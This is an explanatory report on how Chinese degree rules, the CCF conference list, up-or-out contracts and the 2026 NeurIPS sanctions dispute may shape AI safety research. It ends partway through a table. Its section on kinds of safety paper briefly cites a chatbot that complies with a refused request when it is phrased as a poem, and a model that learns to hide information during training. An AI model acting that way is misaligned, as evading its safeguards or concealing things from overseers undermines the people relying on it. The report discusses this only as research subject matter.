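# How Chinese university evaluation systems shape AI safety research

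## Who judges an AI researcher at a Chinese university, and on what?

Universities, funding agencies and governments evaluate research to decide whose work earns a degree, a job, a grant or a promotion. In China this happens at several levels, from a student's own adviser up to the Ministry of Education, and since the 1990s nearly all of them have relied mainly on published papers. They usually counted papers in journals covered by the Science Citation Index (SCI), a commercial database of journals and the citations between them. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, so many departments grade those conferences using a catalogue from the China Computer Federation (the CCF list). In 2020 the central government told universities to stop using SCI counts as the direct basis for judging research.

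AI safety research is work on finding, measuring and reducing the harm that AI systems may do, whether because people misuse them or because the systems behave in ways their developers did not intend. It covers attacks on models and defences against them, training methods that make models follow human intentions, and attempts to understand how models work internally. It does not include using AI to protect ordinary computer networks, although the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" and the two fields often share a laboratory. Safety researchers in Chinese computer science departments are evaluated under the same rules as their colleagues in computer graphics. There is little direct evidence on whether this evaluation influences which safety problems they take up or, if it does, whether the 2020 reform has changed their choices, so any answer rests mostly on the written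 rules, studies of other sciences, and inference from the two.

### A doctoral student

When a Peking University student who has spent several years on the safety of language models wants to graduate, the first judge is the adviser. Under degree rules revised in March 2025 (北京大学, 2025), the adviser must approve the thesis and write detailed comments before the student can apply. The student's school then sends the thesis to at least five expert reviewers, including at least two from other institutions. The review is normally anonymous. If one reviewer objects, the school adds another. If two object, the student cannot defend the thesis and has two years to revise it and try again.

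A student who gets past the reviewers faces a defence panel of at least five people, again with two outsiders. The adviser may not sit on the panel, and two thirds of its members must vote in favour by secret ballot. A degree sub-committee of senior academics from the same or neighbouring disciplines then reviews the file and makes a recommendation. The university's degree committee, chaired by the president, makes the final decision. Other universities arrange the tiers differently. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (上海交通大学), for example, has a committee for each broad division of the university, which sits between the school's committee and the university's.

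None of those steps requires a published paper. Where a publication requirement exists, it comes from the sub-committee, which also writes the degree standards for its discipline. The *Degree Law* (中华人民共和国学位法), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in 2024, requires only that a candidate for an academic doctorate show the ability to do independent research and produce "innovative results". It leaves each university to set and publish specific standards, so one university can accept a good thesis as "innovative results" while another requires a paper at a leading conference.

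National authorities decide which institutions may award doctorates, but they have no vote on whether a particular student gets one. A committee under the State Council, China's cabinet, approves institutions after the education ministry has organised an expert review. Huanqiu (环球网), in an interview with a ministry official, put the number of approved institutions at 504. The ministry and the provincial degree committees also arrange periodic quality checks on degree programmes. A programme that fails must make corrections, and in serious cases it loses the right to award the degree.

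### A new assistant professor

After graduating, the student may apply for a faculty job. In a newspaper essay, Lin Jianhua, a former president of Peking University, described how hiring usually works at universities that appoint faculty on fixed terms before tenure (Lin 2021). A search group advertises the post and invites a shortlist of candidates to visit. Each candidate gives one or two research talks and a teaching talk. The school's academic committee and its dean write a hiring report, a university appointments committee makes the decision, and the president signs it.

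Peking University's *List of Materials for Hiring into the Teaching-Research Track* (引进教研系列人员提交材料清单, 2025) calls for a full CV with a publication list, statements on teaching and research, representative works and at least three letters of recommendation. The school must also compare the strengths and weaknesses of its chosen candidate with those of every other finalist. The school's Communist Party committee supplies a separate report on the candidate's politics and professional ethics.

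Candidates are judged again before their fixed-term contract runs out. Peking University's *List of Materials for Pre-tenure Promotion Review* (预聘晋升评估提交材料清单, 2022) requires at least six substantive letters from outside specialists for promotion from assistant professor to untenured associate professor. The school adds a teaching review, another political and ethical report, its academic committee's vote and a comparison with named peers. Peking University (2025) set out much the same sequence for existing staff who apply for tenured posts, again with six outside reviews, and barred schools from recommending anyone who fails the political and ethical check.

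Chinese universities now evaluate their own academics. Xu (2024), in *Research Evaluation in China*, traced how the power to judge academics for tenure moved from national and provincial authorities to the universities. Under a Henan provincial government notice, which the human resources bureau of Pingdingshan (平顶山市人力资源和社会保障局, 2021) passed on to its own offices, each university drafts its promotion rules after consulting its teachers, runs the reviews, and files the rules with the authorities.

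Research money comes from elsewhere. The main public funder for computing is the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which has other researchers review applications. According to Xu, foundation staff first check each application's eligibility. Specialists then score it separately, and a panel meets to vote on proposals above a threshold. The criteria include originality, scientific value and feasibility, as well as the applicant's research experience and record on earlier grants. For someone one year into a first job, "research experience" can mean little besides papers. Reviewers know who the applicant is but remain anonymous themselves. In 2022 the foundation funded 48,317 of 294,396 applications, or 16.4%.

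The education ministry judges our assistant professor mostly indirectly, by judging the department. An agency under the ministry grades university disciplines every four or five years, and the ministry itself helps to run the Double First-Class programme, which gives extra money and standing to 147 universities. According to the Research on Research Institute's 2025 profile *China*, national grants and awards count directly towards the discipline grades, while journal rankings and citation figures serve as background for expert reviewers. A professor's grant therefore counts twice, once in the promotion file and again in the department's submission, which gives the dean a reason to care about it too. The ministry and the science foundation also judge some researchers directly when they award talent titles, which bring money and status to a small number of people.

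Xu reported that some Chinese academics call evaluation the "conductor's baton", with which the state and the universities signal where research should go. The chain above is less coordinated than that metaphor suggests, because the ministry, the foundation, the school and the outside reviewers each decide something different. But they have all needed evidence that people outside a narrow specialism can compare, and a publication list is the easiest evidence of that kind to use.

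### Conferences and journals

Computer scientists publish much of their finished work at conferences, whereas most other scientists publish theirs in journals and use conference talks to report progress. The leading computing conferences put full papers through peer review, in which other specialists assess them before publication, and nobody expects an accepted paper to appear again in a journal. The custom dates from the field's early decades, when it had few journals of its own and results aged quickly. It persists because journal review can take a year or more, by which time the systems in a machine learning paper may be obsolete.

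Conferences have fixed deadlines. Authors submit a short paper, typically eight to ten pages plus appendices, and three or four reviewers read it without knowing who wrote it. The authors have about a week to answer criticisms before a senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, authors submit in May, get a decision in September and present in December. The big conferences usually accept between a fifth and a third of submissions, and researchers revise rejected papers and send them to the next conference. ICML's deadline is in January and ICLR's is in September, so there is nearly always another deadline within four or five months.

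Conference review differs from journal review in a way that affects what people study. A journal editor can ask for another year of experiments and then publish the result. Conference reviewers have to judge the paper as submitted, often in a few hours alongside several other papers, so it needs a clear claim and complete evidence by the deadline.

SCI counts are also a poor measure of AI research. The SCI covers journals, so a NeurIPS paper adds nothing to the total. A department that wants to credit its AI researchers for the work their field values most needs another measure, which in China is usually the CCF list.

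### How the SCI took hold

In the magazine Nautilus, Naomi Ching describes how Chinese universities came to use journal counts. Her account begins in 1983, when Kuang Yaming, the president of Nanjing University, joined three other presidents in urging the Party leadership to build up a group of world-class universities. The leadership agreed but left Nanjing out. Kuang's successor, Qu Qinyue, had to compete with universities that had far more state support, so he turned to the Science Citation Index (SCI) as a measure that outsiders would respect.

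Nanjing also paid for papers. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, traced China's first cash reward for publication to the university's physics department in about 1990. The reward was 25 US dollars a paper at first and rose to between 60 and 120 dollars by the middle of the decade. (Ching put it at 1,000 yuan per author per paper.) Nanjing led mainland universities in SCI papers every year from 1992 to 1998, and in 1994 it won a place in Project 211, a national programme for elite universities. Other universities copied the rewards. Quan and colleagues later collected 168 reward policies from 100 universities, in which payments for a single paper ranged from 30 to 165,000 dollars.

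Quan and colleagues dated the first use of paper counts in China to the 1980s, while Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022), in *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, put it in the 1990s. The reasons for their appeal are less disputed. Administrators wanted a larger Chinese share of the world's publications, which the SCI measured. Many academics also liked the index because they thought peer review in China favoured seniority and personal connections. Nanjing University praised it on its website as a system that "does not rely on interpersonal relationships". This was a sensible reason to support it, since counting papers could help young researchers without powerful patrons. Anyone who wants to replace counting with expert judgement would have to address the same favouritism.

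By the 2000s, Chinese universities widely judged researchers by how many SCI papers they published. Shu and colleagues found SCI papers among the mandatory requirements for doctoral degrees, hiring, promotion and grants, and Zhang and Sivertsen (2020), in *For China's ambitious research reforms to be successful*, described these indicators as a uniform "currency" across the system. The science and education ministries and three other national bodies had already warned against equating the number of publications with quality in a 2003 decision cited by Xu. A scholar at the University of Science and Technology of China argued in China Daily that SCI papers had long since lost importance at the top universities and that the "worship" persisted at lower-ranked ones. That is one insider's opinion of his own kind of institution, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that national rules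 describe practice in the departments where much AI research happens.

### Kinds of safety paper

Several kinds of safety research suit a conference calendar fairly well. A *benchmark paper* mainly presents a test for comparing models. For example, a team writes 5,000 questions that invite dangerous advice, puts them to twenty chatbots and ranks the answers. A *dataset paper* provides examples for training or testing models, such as 100,000 chatbot replies that human readers have marked as harmful or harmless. An *attack paper* shows that a model or its safeguards can be made to fail. It might show that a chatbot refuses a request in plain language but complies when the user writes it as a poem.

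A *long project* needs more than about a year of work before there is anything to publish. In safety research, this might be explaining how a model comes to hide information during training. The team would have to train many models and invent tools for looking inside them before knowing whether they had a result.

Ching described a real case in chemistry where such a project hurt young researchers' careers. Yu Biao, of the Shanghai Institute of Organic Chemistry, spent four years on a 63-step synthesis of a compound that acts against both bacteria and tumours, which produced one paper. Two of his graduate students had spent six years on the synthesis, and neither found a permanent position afterwards, because each had only that paper to show. *Chinese scholars 'win up to £127,000' for papers in top journals*, in Times Higher Education, repeats an account from Quan and colleagues of a professor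 at the other extreme. Between 2004 and 2009 he published 279 papers in a single journal, all reporting new crystal structures, and collected more than half of his university's reward money for the period.

Neither man worked on AI, and a benchmark in safety research is not equivalent to a crystal structure. Some benchmarks let researchers answer questions they otherwise couldn't, and some attacks expose faults that developers then fix. The categories also overlap, because building a benchmark can be a long project. One whose questions practising virologists must write and check by hand may take two years.

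## How does the CCF list turn a conference paper into credit?

The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, grades conferences and journals A, B or C. It has no power to award degrees or hire anyone, so a university, a laboratory or a single professor decides how much each grade counts. One paper at a top conference can therefore meet the publication requirement in one place but not in another, even if the second place would accept two papers at a lesser conference.

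### How the CCF grades a venue

The CCF list covers ten areas of computing, including AI, security and human-computer interaction, and grades conferences and journals separately in each. *China Computer Society recommends international academic publications* (2013), an early CCF text that survives in machine translation on Alibaba Cloud, explains the grades. A is for a very small number of the world's top venues, where the CCF wanted Chinese researchers to "make breakthroughs". B is for well-known and very important venues, and C is for venues that researchers around the world recognise as important. On the CCF's web page for AI, seven of 40 conferences and four of 62 journals have an A.

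The CCF's academic affairs committee runs each revision. It collects proposals, has specialists in each area discuss them, and submits the results to a final panel. The 2015 revision took a year and ended in a secret ballot, according to a CCF news item that Peking University reposted. Ten conferences and three journals rose to A that year, and no venue lost its grade. For the 2019 edition, the CCF received 233 proposals from 30 of its technical committees. The reviewers considered each venue's influence but also tried to keep the fields roughly balanced, so a field with unusually many strong conferences may not get an A for all of them.

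People follow these decisions closely. In June 2024 the CCF posted a notice that four conferences had changed their names or details, with no change to any grade, and the page's counter later showed about 545,000 views.

Only full papers count. The 2019 notice excluded short papers, demonstrations, technical briefs, summaries and workshop papers, even at a graded conference. Workshops are small meetings attached to a large conference, where researchers present early or unusual work. A good deal of safety research appears there first, but a student who presents at a NeurIPS workshop can put NeurIPS on a CV without the paper counting as A-ranked.

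### A warning that universities ignore

In the same 2019 notice, the CCF called the list a suggestion or reference for the profession, and added that "it is not recommended that any organization would apply the List for academic evaluation". Its reason was that a conference's influence has no direct link to the quality of any one paper in it. The CCF also refused responsibility for disputes that arise from using the list this way.

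The CCF was less wary in 2013, when it seems to have offered the list to universities and research institutions as "a reference for academic evaluation", although the surviving copy of that text is a fragment and the translation is rough. By 2019 the CCF presumably knew how universities were using the list.

Chinese universities were writing the CCF list into their rules, and they still organise much of routine academic life around it. The computing college at China University of Petroleum (2025) sorts its calendar of conference deadlines by CCF grade and refers readers to the CCF's document if a grade is in doubt. A faculty page at Northeastern University in Shenyang lists the grade after each paper. For example, *RegionCache* (2026), a paper on generating images by Li, Ai and colleagues, is labelled "CCF B". The journal IRRJ (2026) told its social media followers that Chinese universities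 often do not "count" publications in venues outside the list. This is the journal's opinion, and it gave no figures, but the degree rules below partly support it.

CCF grades do not bind every department, because some universities grade venues themselves. In August 2019, the committee that oversees computing degrees at Tsinghua University passed its own list of recommended venues to set the basic standard for students' "innovative results". The list has two grades instead of the CCF's three, and the committee consulted academics and citation databases to compile it.

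### Three rules for a doctorate

The first rule appears in *Graduation Requirements*, an undated Lanzhou University page that was online in February 2026. It is probably a laboratory's standard rather than the college's, because it mentions laboratory duties and refers separately to the college's requirements. A doctoral student needs either one paper in an A-ranked venue or "Tier 2" SCI journal, or three papers in B-ranked venues or ordinary SCI journals. Papers at B-ranked conferences must belong to the main conference, which would seem to exclude *Findings*, the companion series in which large language-processing conferences publish sound papers that did not make the main programme. Students who have made "significant contributions" may refer to the college's requirements instead, which suggests that the laboratory requires more than the college does.

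Shanghai Jiao Tong University's engineering school issued a much longer set of rules, *Requirements for PHD students to publish academic papers*, with separate standards for each department and year of enrolment. It is also undated. The latest cohort it mentions enrolled in or after 2019, and the school tells students to check the current rules with their degree secretary, so it is safest to read the document as a record of what the school required around 2019.

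The cyberspace security department, where a student working on attacks against AI models might well enrol, gave three points for an A-ranked paper, two for a B-ranked paper and one for a C-ranked paper. It multiplied those points by 1 for the first author, 0.5 for a student who came second behind the supervisor, and 0 for everyone else. A student needed at least two papers to reach the required four points, and had to be first author on at least one B-ranked paper. The student also had to meet the university's own publication requirement.

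The authorship rule matters for large projects. Suppose five students spend two years building one set of safety tests and publish it as a single A-ranked paper. The first author gets three points towards a degree, and the other four get none. If two students share first authorship, only one of them can use the paper, because the department allowed each paper to count once.

The computer science department added a requirement based on the CCF list to its older journal requirement. Students who enrolled from 2018 needed at least two papers, one of them in a journal covered by the SCI or by the Engineering Index, a similar database. To meet the CCF requirement, they needed either two papers ranked B or better, an A-ranked paper plus one in a C-ranked or designated Chinese journal, or a B-ranked paper plus two in such journals. A student with only two NeurIPS papers would have met the CCF requirement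 but not the journal requirement. The CCF requirement had been looser for students who enrolled between 2009 and 2017, who could meet it with a single A-ranked conference paper.

The third rule comes from one professor, an adviser in software engineering, and covers only that adviser's doctoral students. It appears on a page of Peking University's mathematics site that was online in November 2025 and is also undated. One paper in Nature, Science or a general journal in the Nature family is enough. Otherwise the student needs one paper from the adviser's group A plus two others, one from group B plus three others, or two from group C plus four others. The student must be first or corresponding author, every paper must be a long paper, and a conference paper and its expanded journal version count as one. The adviser drew the groups from the CCF list and an Australian ranking, and wrote that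 they reflect personal research interests and are not meant for wider use. The adviser's students have strong reason to follow the rule, since they cannot apply for a degree without the adviser's approval.

The table shows how three hypothetical students would fare. EMNLP and CoNLL are language-processing conferences rated B and C respectively. The middle column covers only the department's points, not the university's extra requirement.

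| First-author full papers | Lanzhou laboratory | Jiao Tong security department | Peking adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at NeurIPS | Enough | 3 of 4 points | Needs two more |
| Two at EMNLP | Needs one more | Enough | Needs two more |
| One at NeurIPS, one at CoNLL | Enough | Enough | Needs one more |

The Lanzhou laboratory prefers a student with one NeurIPS paper to a student with two at EMNLP, and the Jiao Tong department prefers the reverse. Of the three rules, only Lanzhou's works well for a student with one excellent result and no second paper. The three were issued at different levels, out of an unknown number of such rules, and none establishes what its university requires today. They do show that the CCF leaves open how much a paper in one grade counts relative to a paper in another, which determines whether a rule favours one large piece of work or several small ones.

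### The 2026 edition

The CCF revised the list again in early 2026. In the most important changes for AI, it added ICLR, one of the three largest machine-learning conferences, in grade A and lowered IJCAI, a general AI conference that dates from 1969, from A to B.

The evidence for this comes mostly from outside the CCF. A personal website hosts what it describes as the seventh edition, updated in March 2026 (NeverGpDzy's *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition* (2026)). An unofficial transcription of the AI grades, *CCF评级AI方向整理*, lists ICLR in A and IJCAI in B, as does a Shanghai Jiao Tong University page that was online in June 2026 (Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议*). The Northeastern University page labels an IJCAI paper "CCF B", so at least one academic is already using the new grade. However, in August 2026 the CCF's own web page for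 AI still had IJCAI in A and didn't list ICLR. Probably nobody had updated the page, since the other sources agree.

ICLR first met in 2013, and the CCF did not grade it until thirteen years later. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a separate society, had put ICLR in the top grade of its own list by 2024. IJCAI fell to a B on the CCF list but not in every ranking. *IJCAI 2026*, an entry in the conference directory myhuiban, lists both the CCF's B and an A*, the highest grade in ICORE, an international ranking of computing conferences. The number of AI conferences the CCF ranks A stayed at seven, so it may have moved IJCAI out to let ICLR in. This is a guess, though it would fit the CCF's policy of balance between fields.

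The effect on a student depends on the details of local rules. Jiao Tong's security department applied the list in force when a student was admitted. If that rule still stands, a student who arrived in 2022 gets three points for an IJCAI paper and no CCF points for an ICLR paper, while one who arrived in September 2026 gets two points for IJCAI and three for ICLR. The Peking adviser's page still had IJCAI in group A in late 2025, and this presumably won't change until the adviser edits it.

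Rules that rely on someone else's ranking can also stay in force after the ranking stops being updated. The Jiao Tong department gave the same points for papers in journals in the top three tiers of a ranking by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In March 2026, Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's library told staff and students in its *Notice on Accessing the CAS Journal Ranking* (2026) that the academy's library would stop updating the ranking that year.

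### Where a safety paper can earn an A

Safety researchers can submit to many A-ranked venues if their work looks like machine learning or computer security. The AI row below uses the unofficial transcription of the 2026 grades. The security row uses the 2022 edition, whose journal grades appear in a copy at East China Normal University.

| Area | A-ranked conferences | A-ranked journals |
|---|---|---|
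| AI | AAAI, ACL, CVPR, ICCV, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | Artificial Intelligence, IJCV, JMLR, TPAMI |
| Security | CCS, CRYPTO, EUROCRYPT, IEEE S&P, NDSS, USENIX Security | Journal of Cryptology, TDSC, TIFS |

A paper on making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests could go to NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or ACL. A paper on fooling an image classifier would suit CVPR or ICCV, which cover computer vision. The security conferences accept papers on attacking and defending AI models, although CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT cover cryptography and are rarely relevant to safety researchers. A study of how people come to trust a faulty AI adviser might suit CHI or CSCW, which are rated A under human-computer interaction.

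Some newer venues that publish safety research are missing from the transcribed AI grades, including the Conference on Language Modeling, which first met in 2024, and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, also missing, has no submission deadlines and asks reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, without requiring them to find the result important. A researcher with a careful but unfashionable result might therefore prefer it to NeurIPS, but a Chinese student under a rule like those above would have to ask whether the paper would count. Much safety work, especially from AI companies, appears only as online reports, which have no grade to convert into credit.

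A prestigious conference can attract Chinese authors even without a CCF grade. Researchers at Chinese universities sent large numbers of papers to ICLR for years before the CCF graded it, because they wanted the international reputation and some departments gave credit under other lists. A small, new safety conference doesn't have the prestige to attract authors in this way.

### Submissions after a listing

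The CCF's grades can also change the submissions a journal receives. The 2026 edition gave a C to ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems (TORS), a young journal about software that suggests films and products. By 8 March, a writer on a website for recommender-systems researchers had published *ACM TORS enters the Chinese CCF ranking*, an essay on what would follow.

The writer welcomed the journal's listing but expected it to cause problems. Some Chinese universities and funders use points weighted by CCF grade, so a paper in the journal would now count for more in hiring, promotion, graduation and grant reports. Authors who used to consider whether a journal suited their community would start looking for the one that gave the most credit for a given effort. The journal would receive more good papers, and its editors could be choosier. It would also receive more hurried or repackaged manuscripts,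 along with honest ones from people unfamiliar with the field's standards for experiments. Editors have to read a weak paper before rejecting it, and may have to find reviewers for it, so the extra work could grow faster than the benefit. The essay recommended submission checklists and quicker rejections.

The essay offers informed opinion and a forecast, since it appeared before the listing could have had much effect, and it has no submission counts. The mechanism is plausible, though, and would apply to any specialist safety journal that gained a grade. Even at ICLR, which went from no grade to an A and had its first deadline after the change in September 2026, a rise in Chinese submissions would be hard to attribute to the CCF because the big AI conferences were already growing quickly.

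### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

Two weeks or so after the new edition appeared, the CCF threatened to use the list as a sanction.

NeurIPS belongs to a foundation in California, which has to obey American sanctions law. On 23 March the conference published a handbook for its 2026 meeting with a new rule against accepting papers from anyone on the US Treasury's list of "Specially Designated Nationals", or from anyone it reasonably believed to represent or be affiliated with them. 聯合新聞網's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, a Taiwanese news report, cited the Chinese outlet Caixin as saying that the conference had usually handled sanctions case by case after accepting a paper, but that authors could now be ineligible before review. The state newspaper Global Times, in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, counted 873 Chinese entities on the list.

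The CCF replied on 25 March, demanding that NeurIPS "immediately correct its erroneous practices", in the translation that SoylentNews (2026) reposted from The Register. It asked Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for the conference and submitting papers to it, and threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list if the conference did not change its practices. The next day, the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list of recommended conferences.

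On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies, went further and stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also announced that it would not recognise papers from that conference as representative works, the small set of outputs a researcher submits for judgement, in applications to any CAST project. These projects include funding and talent programmes, according to The News International's *China boycotts global AI conference following restrictions from US-sanctioned research entities*. But CAST would still recognise whatever academic standing the relevant Chinese society gave a paper after its own assessment.

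NeurIPS apologised the same day. It blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, corrected a link in the handbook, clarified the policy and welcomed papers "from all compliant institutions and individuals". The conference did not claim to be exempt from sanctions law. Press reports had named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the excluded companies, but the apology concerned the wording and the link, so those reports don't reliably show whom the corrected policy excludes.

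The CCF's threat to remove NeurIPS from its list had force because so many universities do what its 2019 notice advised against. If they treated the list only as reading advice, the removal would have been symbolic. Under a rule like the Jiao Tong department's, it would have cut the CCF credit for a NeurIPS paper from three points to zero, regardless of the paper's quality, at least for students admitted after the removal. In a department that always follows the latest edition, a student halfway through a NeurIPS project could have lost the credit at once. The paper deadline was 6 May, six weeks after the CCF's statement.

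The list may not have forced the apology. Within a few days, NeurIPS also faced the loss of Chinese authors and reviewers and CAST's refusal to provide money or recognition. NeurIPS said it was correcting a mistake.

It is also unclear how the dispute ended on the Chinese side. The apology partly met the CCF's condition, and the Jiao Tong page still listed NeurIPS in grade A in June, with the May deadline beside it. The listing is weak evidence that the CCF did not carry out its threat, because a university page can be out of date, as the CCF's own page was in August. It is not clear from the late March reports whether CAST dropped its refusal to recognise the 2026 papers. A Chinese researcher with a safety paper at the Sydney meeting this December would need to ask CAST before listing the paper in an application.

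## What do contracts, promotion and talent titles reward?

A doctoral graduate who becomes an assistant professor has met one publication requirement and soon faces another. Many leading Chinese universities hire young academics on up-or-out contracts, which end unless the holder wins promotion. Those who stay can compete for talent titles, most of which have an age limit. Even good research may therefore be finished too late to count towards its author's contract review or application for a title.

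### The up-or-out contract

Tsinghua University began trying the up-or-out system in 1993, borrowing from American tenure. In *"Up or Out" in Chinese Universities* (2018), the newspaper Legal Weekend reported that Tsinghua's contracts ran for three years and that staff could hold at most two in a junior post or three in a middle-ranking one. At other universities, the newspaper found probation periods of three to nine years. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, reported that six years is typical and that only a few dozen universities, including most of the elite ones, apply up-or-out in full. A few hundred more use milder versions, such as withholding housing subsidies from staff who miss their targets.

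The targets are mostly papers and grants. Cai Zhenhua, who teaches public administration at Xiangtan University, said in Zou (2025), *'Up-or-out' rule ebbs at universities*, that staff who missed the targets faced dismissal, demotion or transfer.

Meeting the targets may not be enough, because many universities also limit the number of promotions. Liu and Wang (2020), in *What Is Real "Up or Out"?*, contrasted this with American universities, where they said anyone who reaches the standard can be promoted. That description is too flattering to American tenure, but a limit on promotions does affect how freely researchers can take risks. A researcher whose contract requires only five papers can spend the last year on something risky once those are published. If ten people are competing for two posts, the same researcher has a reason to keep publishing, because rivals may have more papers.

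In *How "Up or Out" Distorts the University Talent System*, the Chinese science magazine The Intellectual interviewed a researcher who had watched a university move from fixed targets to open competition. He recalled a university leader telling young staff at a 2017 meeting that most of them could not stay, and that some departments might keep one person out of several hundred. The magazine found no other record of the meeting.

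The judges at the final stage often work in other fields. Chen Mang, who became an associate professor at Southeast University in 2017, told Legal Weekend that professors voted on his case whether or not they understood his research. He had made time to help some of them write books and supervise students, because they had votes. Voters who don't understand a candidate's research have good reason to rely on the publication list.

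Peking University's 2018 rules for existing staff who moved onto the tenure track set the tenure review for the last year of the contract. Anyone who failed could ask for up to one more year before leaving. Some universities find unsuccessful staff another kind of job. In 2014 Tsinghua declined to renew the contract of Fang Yanhua, an English lecturer who had reached the nine-year limit. Former students sent more than 50 letters asking the university to keep her as a teacher, and she eventually took an administrative post.

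Leaving a university job can be harder in China than in the United States. *Risks of the Tenure-Track Reform* (Zhu, 2021) pointed out that a Chinese academic's job may be tied to housing, health insurance and a child's school place through the household registration system. Universities are also reluctant to hire someone another university has dismissed. A dismissed academic cannot count on a court to hear the case either. *How Courts Should Decide Up-or-Out Disputes* (Li, 2021) compared lawsuits over academic appointments and found that some courts treated them as ordinary contract disputes, while others refused to hear what they considered a university's internal business. A young researcher who knows this has good reason to exceed the written targets by a wide margin.

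### Wuhan University in 2018

The best-known dispute over these contracts followed Wuhan University's 2018 review of the first academics it had hired on "3+3" contracts, which consist of two three-year terms. A post on the question-and-answer site Zhihu claimed that only 4 of 119 had won permanent posts. That figure was probably wrong, but more than three million people viewed the post.

Bian Jinluan, the university's deputy head of personnel, gave different figures to China Youth Daily (2018), in *Behind the Debate over Wuhan University's Reform*. The university had hired 112 lecturers on these contracts since 2015, and 69 were reaching the end of their first term. Forty-eight people applied for permanent posts, including 42 on the new contracts, and the university appointed six. Li counted four successes among the 42, which is consistent with Bian's figures if the other two appointees held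 different contracts. On Li's count, about one in ten of the contract staff who applied succeeded.

Most of the rest did not lose their jobs that year. Bian said that six years was the normal trial period and that appointment after three was for exceptional candidates. Others could sign for a second term if their department agreed, and most of those renewals were already complete. The Intellectual later divided the six appointments by the 69 expiring terms and reported an elimination rate above 91%, but that rate counts people who still had three years left as eliminated. The number who had to leave would have become clear only around 2021.

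The file of one successful applicant, seen by the newspaper, showed a doctorate finished in 2015, 21 papers in SCI journals, most as first author, and several national and provincial grants. Three of the papers were among the most cited in their fields. A colleague who had spent the same years on one long project would have had very little to list.

### More papers, and what else?

*Does the Tenure-Track System Raise Research Productivity?* (Yin, 2020) is the most ambitious Chinese estimate of how these contracts affect output. Using data on 148 universities from 2015 to 2019, Yin compared the change in publications at universities that adopted the system between 2016 and 2018 with the change at those that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between universities and trends common to all of them. Yin also controlled for university ranking, size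 and research funding.

Adoption raised the number of papers in international journals by 26.55% relative to the sample average. Yin then compared universities that threatened to dismiss anyone who missed promotion with those that only set research targets for the first contract. International papers rose by 103.02% in the first group and fell in the second. Yin suggested that targets set below the usual promotion standard gave ambitious staff no extra reason to publish and did not make their colleagues compete.

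An effect of 103% is hard to believe, though the direction of the result is more credible. New staff make up a small part of a university in the first three years of such a policy, so they could hardly double its output, even if their arrival also pressured colleagues into writing more. Universities that introduced strict contracts may also have been hiring quickly or spending more at the same time. For those that adopted the system in 2016, the data contain only one earlier year, which isn't enough to show that their output had been growing at the same rate as other universities'.

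It is not even clear whether these contracts raise or lower research output. Yin also described a survey by Yang and Li of young staff at 45 state key laboratories, which found no significant effect on the number or quality of papers. In earlier work, Yin had followed one provincial university for five years and found that its total output barely changed because it kept many people who had published little, and a contract gives staff little reason to publish more if they expect the university not to enforce it.

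Yin counted papers but did not measure their quality. At the strict universities, papers in the Chinese Science Citation Database, which covers domestic science journals, fell as international papers rose. Some of the international gain may have come from researchers sending abroad work they would previously have published in China. That fits the tenure rules of the time. *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (2018) reported that most top-tier universities required international publications for tenure, while second-tier universities usually accepted Chinese ones instead.

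The effect on choice of topic matters more for safety research, and the best data on it come from the United States. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) followed more than 12,000 academics in 15 disciplines. Their publication rates rose steeply before tenure and peaked just before they received it. Afterwards, output usually stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and fell in fields such as mathematics. Nearly everyone continued at least one line of research from before tenure, but more than half also began a new one. The new work was more novel but produced fewer highly cited papers.

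These results are consistent with the idea that people put off risky work until their jobs are safe, but they do not prove it, since academics also become older, better known and better funded around the time they get tenure. The results are even weaker evidence about China, because American departments usually rely on outside letters and seldom announce how many papers they require. Zhu argued that Chinese contracts push young staff to choose subjects that yield quick results over slow, uncertain ones, but offered no data on their choices. Cai made the same complaint to Zou, naming archaeology and basic technologies among the fields that suffer.

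Chinese universities are now changing these contracts in opposite directions. Zou reported in August 2025 that several were advertising posts without up-or-out terms, partly to attract applicants. One of them, Ocean University of China, exempted only "high-level talent", whom it would appoint directly as professors. It had once required postdoctoral researchers to become associate professors within two years, according to Liu and Wang.

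Tongji University in Shanghai, by contrast, will review untenured staff every three years, according to a July 2026 notice described in Times Higher Education's *'An earthquake in Chinese academia'* (2026). Tenured staff will have a full assessment every six years and an interim one after three. Staff who fail could face a pay cut, demotion or dismissal. A month after the notice, Tongji had not said what it would assess. Futao Huang, who studies higher education at Hiroshima University, warned that the policy could encourage short-term publishing, depending on the criteria.

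Similar reviews elsewhere have had mixed results. Times Higher Education's *If China ends tenure, will its research excellence suffer?* cited a 2026 analysis of tenured finance academics, who produced 21% more working papers after their universities introduced reviews. Several measures of quality held steady or improved. But research-active professors became more likely to leave, and the universities later hired assistant professors with weaker records. If Tongji's tenured staff respond similarly, the university could produce more papers but lose the people best placed to supervise long projects.

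### Talent titles and their age limits

Academics call talent titles "hats". The education ministry has awarded the Changjiang Scholar title since 1998, and the National Natural Science Foundation has run its main award for young scientists since 1994. When the foundation renamed its awards in 2025, the Distinguished Young Scholars fund became Category A of the Young Scientists Fund, the Excellent Young Scientists fund became Category B, and the ordinary starter grant became Category C. Many people still use the old short names, *jieqing* for Category A and *youqing* for Category B.

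The table gives approximate figures for science and engineering. The figures for the foundation reflect its 2025 rules and recent award rounds, and the Changjiang figures date from the 2010s.

| Award | Applicants must be under | Awards a year | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changjiang distinguished professor | About 45 | 150 | 200,000 yuan a year for five years |
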